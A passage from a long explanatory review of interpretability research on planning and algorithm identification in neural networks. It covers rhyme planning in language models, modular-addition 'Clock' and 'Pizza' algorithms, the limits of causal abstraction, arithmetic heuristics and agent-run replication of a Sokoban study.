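These results show that correctly identifying an algorithm is not enough to predict a network's output. Researchers also need to know what else affects the output and which influence is stronger. Someone who knew only about Leela's look-ahead would expect it to solve many of the forgotten puzzles, but it solves none. The wrong moves also don't show that Leela failed to look ahead, because most of these positions have the same internal signs of look-ahead as the ones it solves.

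Something similar can happen in language models. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that the right answer can be read from a model's intermediate layers even when the model selects a different one in the end.

Sandmann and colleagues say they have not explained exactly how Leela implements its preference for safety. The part of the last layer that processes each square separately is an obvious candidate because it makes an unusually large contribution to the stream, but they have not traced the override through its weights. Stockfish's formulas are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and they judge a position just one move ahead. The causal experiments also cover only one network. That network rescales the stream after every addition, which might contribute to the late reversals, but there is no Leela network that rescales at a different point to compare it with.

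## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A language model outputs one token per forward pass, just as Leela outputs one move, but it can also compute information about later tokens during that pass. To choose correctly between "a" and "an", for example, it needs some information about the word that follows. Attention heads can also draw on the activations at all earlier positions, so a word that the model represents at the end of one line can influence every token in the next line.

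Rhyme is a good test of planning because it constrains a word several tokens away. A model could *improvise* the second line of a couplet, writing whatever fits so far and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, but then it may find no rhyming word that makes sense. It could instead pick the last word first and write towards it.

### Reading a future word and using it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that decoding a future word from a model is not enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although counting this way requires no planning. They set two causal conditions instead. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word causes the model to output that word later than the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write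 earlier words that prepare for it.

A model can meet the first condition without the second. When it writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But "is" would probably come next anyway, so the representation of "Austin" did not affect the words before it.

### Rabbit and habit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

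The best-known evidence for both kinds of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked it for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace the word "rabbit" back through the network. They found that much of its support came from the line break, before the second line had begun, although they had expected the model to improvise. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line.

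When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead and dropped the "like". They then suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token at a time, and it changed the final word only when applied at the line break.

They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The couplet no longer rhymes, but the line leads naturally to its last word. This is good evidence of backward planning, because a word forced in at the last moment would rarely fit so well.

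The 70% figure measures how well the model follows a plan researchers inserted, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model sometimes improvises. The test of different positions used a single poem. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, so other groups have turned to open ones.

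### How planning changes with size in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with problems that require planning only one word ahead. One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the model should write "an" first. All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when that was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a".

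Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models below 14B parameters could work out the number of dogs remaining but did not use it to choose the verb, so they still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Features for "accountant" were active inside the models before they wrote the article. Switching such features off made the models less likely to write "an" where they had previously been right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had been wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither switching the features off nor multiplying them had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default.

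The "accountant" features influence the choice of "an" mostly through other features, including some that promote a particular article. The "accountant" features could also push the output towards "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To isolate this direct effect, the researchers repeated the experiment with all other features frozen, and the effect was much weaker.

In couplets, by contrast, the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time but showed little preparation for the rhyme during most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound.

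Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the earlier words in the new line helped lead to that rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the new one, and had the models finish each while still steering them toward the new rhyme. The models reached it about equally often from either line. The researchers conclude that the models planned the rhyme ahead but hardly adjusted the earlier words to lead to it.

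This test could miss some backward planning, because the steering supplies the new rhyme regardless of the line's wording. Without steering, the models used the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time when continuing from the original line, but only about 60% when continuing from the new one. That could mean the new line suited the original rhyme less well. However, the test used only couplets that the model rhymed correctly, which inflates the near-100% figure.

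The models did show signs of planning over short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active in the 14B model before it wrote the phrase ending in that word, such as a feature for "night" before "in the night". Adding such features while models continued simple children's stories sometimes made them write a whole phrase leading up to the word, and this happened more often in larger models.

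### Is planning universal from one billion parameters?

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much stronger conclusion, that this kind of planning is universal in language models from 1B parameters upwards. The study tested 23 models of up to 32B parameters from Qwen3, Google's Gemma 2 and 3, and Meta's Llama 3.

Their steering method needs no transcoder. They averaged the activations at the end of 85 first lines with one rhyme sound, did the same for another sound, and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times this difference at the last word of a new first line changed the rhyme in every model. One couplet's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly.

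Changing the rhyme this way isn't enough to show planning. Steering at the last word may have much the same effect as replacing that word, and a model that looks back for the rhyme only when it needs one would respond too. To test whether the words before the rhyme lead towards it, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the remaining words do lead towards a rhyme, the model should produce the right sound more often than chance, even without the first line. All the models did, and lines written under steering led to their new rhymes about as reliably as unsteered lines led to theirs.

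A shared topic could explain part of this for ordinary couplets, because the first line influences what the second is about. It explains the steered lines less convincingly, since the average covers many first lines for each sound. So there is evidence of some backward planning even in small models, but above-chance results are not enough to call it universal.

The two studies' results on "a" and "an" also seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues could change the article in all 23 models by steering towards a different answer, whereas the smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. Both results can be right, because a small model's connection from the noun to the article may be too weak to overcome its tendency to write "a" unless steering strengthens the noun's representation.

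### A rhyme at the line break that most models ignore

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned rhyme was represented at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme strongly from that position only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui looked for a plan at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and compared the information that probes could decode with the information the models used.

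In ordinary text, a probe trained to predict the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, but probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better. In the largest model of each of the three families, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the next line.

Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a first line with a similar meaning but a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the share of completions that took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

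| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The other nine models also had rates of 7% or less at the line break. So in nearly all the models, later words take the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. The copy at the line break may be a by-product of attention to that word.

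Gemma 3 27B works differently. Patching the last word is effective in its early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only what these heads copied changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be sampling error.

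These figures count only the final rhyme, so they show where the model keeps the information but not whether it affects the words in between. Maar and colleagues give more direct evidence of such an effect in Gemma 2 9B. In one couplet, steering at the line break changed the words after "And stood for years, enduring" from "every trick" to "sun and rain", altering the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Across four examples, patching two attention heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between two such continuations. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly affect the output near the end of the second line.

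### No sign of a plan at the line break in small models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They concluded that the model had improvised, because features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. The sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" both contributed to the model's choice of "habit".

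Another study of small models, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), initially reported replicating the Haiku result. It tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on poems that stop just before the last word. Suppressing features for the rhyme in "about" and adding one for "around" raised the probability of "around" in Gemma from about 5 in 100 million to 46%. As in Haiku, this worked at only one position, but here it was the last token before the rhyme, where a feature for a word can directly push the output towards that word. According to a July 2026 correction, the line break has no effect on the rhyme in these models.

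*Prolepsis* is Jacopin's term for early commitment, in which a model settles on an answer in its earlier layers, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it. "Early" refers to layers within a forward pass, not to words written in advance. The logit lens showed rhyming words from layer 14 of Gemma's 26 layers through to the last. In Llama, which has 16 layers, they appeared and then faded. Jacopin suggests that 16 layers are enough for a model to search for a rhyme but not to commit to one.

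This is at best a hypothesis. The two models differ in much more than depth, and "search" here means little more than that rhyming words appear partway through. The evidence from skipping layers is also hard to interpret. Gemma rhymed in 2 of 10 couplets with all its layers, in none when layers 22 to 25 were skipped, and in 8 when only layers 24 and 25 were skipped.

A model has nothing to plan when the poem it is given stops just before the last word, so a follow-up had it write the whole line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B toward a chosen word at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the chosen word and keeps the original rhyme.

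The transcoders might have lacked the right features, and they varied in quality. The strongest effect just before the rhyme differed by a factor of more than a million depending on which one Jacopin used. Jacopin therefore ran a further test without transcoders, replacing Gemma's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from an almost identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%, so planning at this position must be very rare in Gemma 2 2B, if it happens at all. Jacopin calls improvisation the simplest explanation but doesn't claim to have shown it, because the only evidence for it is the failure to find a plan.

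This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models. It is also consistent with the weak backward planning that Maar and colleagues found, because they mostly steered at the last word of the first line and Jacopin at the line break. A small model could attend to the last word of the first line throughout the second line, and that word could influence a few words before the rhyme without the model storing a plan at the line break.

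### Programs and stacks of blocks

The carrot couplet was one use of a more general test. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions. Its direction must promote that token, and subtracting it at an earlier point must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the token appears, they count the model as improvising. They exclude cases where the later token is already in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

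The researchers applied this to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solves. The model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, and the results for the other 36 were unclear. In one task, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Partway through the sorting command, it writes a comma and then an instruction containing that 1. When the researchers suppressed a feature that promotes "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never specified what to sort by.

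Another example is less convincing. The program has to compute a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), using a formula that contains *n* + 2. The researchers trace the plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" seems to come before the words that name the number, and activations in such a model cannot depend on later tokens, so the feature at that point can't be a plan for this formula. Removing it may change the program for some other reason, so meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a plan.

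In an older study, *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7B models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on the best solutions to puzzles that involve moving coloured blocks between stacks. Before the first step, a probe could predict the block involved in the sixth step with 51% accuracy, and it did better on nearer steps. The initial and final arrangements are both in the prompt and together determine the solution, so the probe may partly be using information about the puzzle rather than a plan.

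To test for causal effects, Men and colleagues hid the blocks named in all previous steps, then revealed those from one step. Revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. This shows that the model uses its earlier moves, which it needs to do anyway to keep track of the blocks, but not that it was already considering the sixth step when it wrote the second.

### Several candidates, but no known comparison

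Claude 3.5 Haiku represents at least two candidate rhymes at once, since "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break and suppressing "rabbit" leads the model to use "habit" instead. Having an alternative to the planned word goes beyond simple look-ahead, but it would count as search only if the model also assessed the candidates by some criterion and chose between them.

None of the experiments shows that the model chooses between the rhymes by evaluating the line each would need. The first line could activate both words directly, with "rabbit" stronger because rabbits are associated with carrots. A test could make a line ending in "rabbit" hard to write, for example by asking for a second line without animals, and check whether "habit" becomes the stronger of the two at the line break. A switch would still be ambiguous if the instruction suppressed animal words directly.

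Among the open models, the closest thing to a choice between plans appeared in the tetrahedral-number coding task. The version of Gemma 2 2B without instruction tuning had some features promoting the "2" of the right formula and others promoting a minus sign from a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula, but wrote the right one when Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features. The two options competed, but there is no evidence that the model evaluated them, and the doubt about the "2" applies here too. Language models do test one attempt after another in their written reasoning, as the Countdown model did, but nobody has shown them doing so before choosing a rhyme.

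These studies cover only one proprietary model, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024, and open models with at most 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen3 generations. Newer and larger models may plan more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could encourage planning more than ordinary next-token training does. Size alone doesn't reliably predict planning, though, since Gemma 3 27B uses the rhyme at the line break and the larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't.

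## When the evidence fits more than one algorithm

Most studies of planning and search test one proposed explanation of how a network works. A good result shows that the explanation fits the evidence, but another explanation that nobody tested might fit just as well.

Even in simple arithmetic, the evidence can fit more than one algorithm. Researchers have a well-tested explanation of how one small transformer does modular addition, but other networks learn the same task perfectly and compute the answer differently.

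### Two ways to add on a clock

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 58. The familiar explanation is that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, which they call the *Clock* algorithm. On an ordinary clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2.

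Some of the networks instead use what Zhong and colleagues call the *Pizza* algorithm. It also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7. The midpoint of 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. The midpoint of every pair with this sum is on the line from 1 to 7, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

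The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and $w$ sets their spacing around the circle. Both scores are highest for the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and falls to 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle.

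The Clock formula predicts that the score of the right answer does not depend on the gap between the two numbers. This was true in a standard one-layer transformer, but not in a version with fixed, equal attention weights. When the researchers kept only one circle in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a partial success.

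The Pizza network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. The circles space the numbers differently, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. As attention got stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from mostly learning the Pizza algorithm to mostly learning the Clock. This is probably because the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the rest of the layer can easily compute. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have been close, but nobody worked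 out how they add.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or one depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number by its remainders, so any number from 0 to 11 can be identified by its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Since 59 is prime, the networks can only approximate this. One group of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number, other groups respond at other spacings, and together they single out the answer. Networks can therefore share this general method but carry it out differently.

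### Many explanations of one tiny network

Zhong and colleagues could tell their two algorithms apart because they knew both and had found a measurement that differs between them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass if researchers apply only the standard tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to try every possibility.

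One common strategy starts by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. The next step is to interpret the neurons in a circuit, and even one neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron simply adds up its inputs, counting true as 1 and false as 0:

| Inputs | Activation | Read as true above 0.5 | Read as true above 1.5 |
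|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | false | false |
| One true | 1 | true | false |
| Both true | 2 | true | true |

The neuron computes "or" under the first reading and "and" under the second. A reading counts only if it is also consistent with the readings of connected neurons. Even with this restriction, the circuits had an average of about 536 complete interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total.

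The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, while another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". To test a match, researchers patch in the chosen neurons' activations from another input and compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of cases where the two agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements.

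These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations, and when a function has only four possible inputs, tests can rule out few explanations. But larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once did reduce the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare neurons.

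Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for XOR, because the explanations agree on all four possible inputs. It is less reasonable for a network that will be used on new inputs, where explanations that agree on every tested input may predict different behaviour, as in the dispute about Leela.

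### When the mapping supplies the algorithm

A network may spread one quantity over many neurons, so researchers often train a mapping to find it. The mapping $\varphi$ rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers without losing any information. The researchers swap some of these numbers for those from another input and convert the result back into activations:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\operatorname{swap}(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \varphi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

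Here $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the input under test and $h_{\text{source}}$ from the other input. If the output then changes as the algorithm predicts, researchers usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm. This approach is called *causal abstraction*.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\varphi$ can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild conditions one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, which makes the conclusion uninformative. The main conditions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can produce every possible output under some setting of its activations, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

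If a layer keeps all the information about the input, $\varphi$ can recover that input and compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it. After the swap, $\varphi$ can set the activations to whatever values produce the output the algorithm requires. The mapping then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a way to produce the answer.

Experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. The researchers used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the language model has to name the recipient. Their proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently complex mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights, even though these models couldn't do the task. With a linear mapping, the match was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

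The complex mappings did much worse when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. This suggests that testing on new cases can help tell a real match from a false one, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build their reply around this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that even a very complicated mapping gives researchers a kind of control over the network. But they argue that people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in unobserved cases, which requires a mapping that follows how the system itself represents things.

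Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether both pairs match or both differ. One possible algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results. If the child uses this algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A mapping that worked only for the original pictures would give no reason to expect this. They conclude that researchers have to restrict the mappings, but that the right restriction may differ between systems and tasks.

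### The cost of simple mappings

The most common restriction allows only linear mappings, often just rotations, which change the directions along which researchers read the activations. Researchers who use this restriction may miss an algorithm whose quantities the network stores in some other way. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that memorise sequences of symbols and use the size of an activation vector to record a symbol's position. A method limited to separate directions would not find these positions.

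Linear mappings can also produce false matches. For example, the invented robot's move depends only on $A$, the lamp in the present room, and not on $B$, the lamp in the next room. A researcher could describe the same two activations with $u = B$ and $v = A - B$, which means $B = u$ and $A = u + v$.

Suppose both lamps are on the left, so $A$, $B$ and $u$ are −1 and $v$ is 0. The researcher copies in $u = 1$ from an input where the next room's lamp is on the right. This changes $B$ to 1, but also changes $A$ to 1 + 0 = 1. The log-odds of going right rise from −4 to +4. The robot appears to choose its move by looking one room ahead, but only because the mapping has connected an activation that distinguishes the inputs to a different one that controls the output.

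Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found such false connections in real language models. In one test, they looked for a feature that makes a verb singular or plural depending on the gender of the sentence's subject. English has no such rule, so a competent model should not have learned one, but a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation made it look as if the model had learned this one.

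Their second example is one that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. With the same kind of mapping, the researchers found two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to represent the carry. Replacing their values with those from a sum without a carry could change the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed both dimensions, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it can add almost as well without them. Other parts of the model might have compensated, or it might also represent the carry non-linearly somewhere else.

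Rotations offer some protection against false matches, since they could not isolate a carried one in this model, but Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce them under stricter conditions. Patching all the activations at one position, as in the chess experiments, avoids this problem because it involves no trained mapping. Steering with a probe may not avoid it, because the probe's direction might happen to influence an unrelated part of the output. Adding that direction would then change the behaviour and make the probe's label look right.

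### Arithmetic by many small rules

A language model may do arithmetic without carrying. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. Llama 3 8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't work through the digits one by one as people do. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the later layers, which process each position separately, produce the answer.

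About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, do most of the computation. Many respond to simple patterns. One neuron activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly, but together they can raise it above the rest. Suppose one group raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer, is raised by all three.

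Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*. Their program compared each neuron's activity with a list of patterns and assigned at least one pattern to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points on average for problems that fit the pattern, and by less for other problems. The model still solved many of the problems that fit the pattern, partly because several other patterns also support each answer.

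This is good evidence that the neurons cause the answers, but weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm. The made-up example with 158 uses a range and two remainders, and a program that systematically combined enough ranges and remainders would be an algorithm for subtraction. Other researchers have found wave-like representations of numbers in language models, like those in the modular-addition networks. Nikankin and colleagues consider these representations part of a larger mixture. The model's mistakes favour their view, because a complete algorithm would not fail on scattered problems. On the problems the model got wrong, it had enough relevant neurons, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

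The researchers also chose the list of patterns themselves, as they acknowledge. A neuron counted as a match if its activity overlapped enough with a listed pattern, so the researchers would have missed a more unusual rule or given it a familiar label.

### Scale, labour and guesswork

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying a network. Researchers can start with a concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition or a planned move, and look for the part of the network that represents it. They can also divide the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then test the descriptions.

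The first approach takes less work, but a trained mapping, like a probe, can detect only what somebody thought to look for. According to Méloux and colleagues, nobody has a systematic way of choosing which algorithms to try. It is easy to leave out the right one. For example, few people would think of adding two numbers by finding the midpoint between them, as the Pizza algorithm does.

Starting from the network can reveal such surprises, but the work grows quickly with the network's size. Even the Sokoban network has some channels without labels, and the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has too many features for any team to inspect them all. Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks and still had to leave out the denser circuits because there were too many to list.

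Researchers can reduce the work by explaining one input at a time, for example with feature graphs, but an accurate explanation of one input may not help much with the next. In Llama 3 8B, about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation matter only for that operation, and different subtractions rely on different combinations of neurons. A complete account of 226 − 68 would therefore leave out many of the rules the model needs for other problems. A few examples may be enough to reveal a single general algorithm, but a network that uses thousands of small rules may have no short explanation.

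The choice of examples can hide this difference. To reduce noise, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the important components using only problems that the model solved, as many studies do. This makes the mechanism look more reliable than it is. Wrong answers can also make a mechanism look less reliable than it is, since Leela sometimes got the answer wrong even though its look-ahead worked.

Unexplained parts of a circuit are another problem, because they can matter more than their size suggests. In the arithmetic circuit, 9% of the top neurons fitted no pattern on the list, and inspecting them by hand did not reveal what they do. They may be noisy versions of the known rules or part of a method that the list didn't include. Testing how much performance the labelled neurons preserve alone would put a limit on how much the others could contribute, but it would not show what they do.

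### AI agents and the Sokoban network

AI systems could take over much of this labour. Du and Chung tested this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), using the planning study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-authored. They gave agents the trained Sokoban network and the game, and asked whether the network forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The agents had no access to the internet or to the study's results.

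The agents worked in *Station*, a software environment in which they choose their own research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. Each run started with six agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A supervising agent kept the others from abandoning difficult questions too soon, and every agent regularly had to reconsider whether its work was important. No human intervened during the runs.

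Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original study's results into 11 findings. Station recovered 8.33 of them on average, or 75.8%. Without the supervisor and the regular reassessments, it recovered 57.9%. Two other research systems, given the same experiment time, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, often because early on they chose unsuitable quantities to probe.

Station did best at reading future actions from the network's activations. It did less well at explaining how plans form and at the causal experiments, which change the plans to redirect the player. It also missed the finding that the network builds its plans from both ends.

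The original study came out in 2025, so the language models may have seen it in training. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the score, since the less successful systems used the same models. The question also helped the agents considerably by telling them to look for plans, so they didn't have to guess the right concept. Du and Chung measured success by agreement with a single paper, so an agent that found a different, equally well-supported mechanism would have earned no credit.
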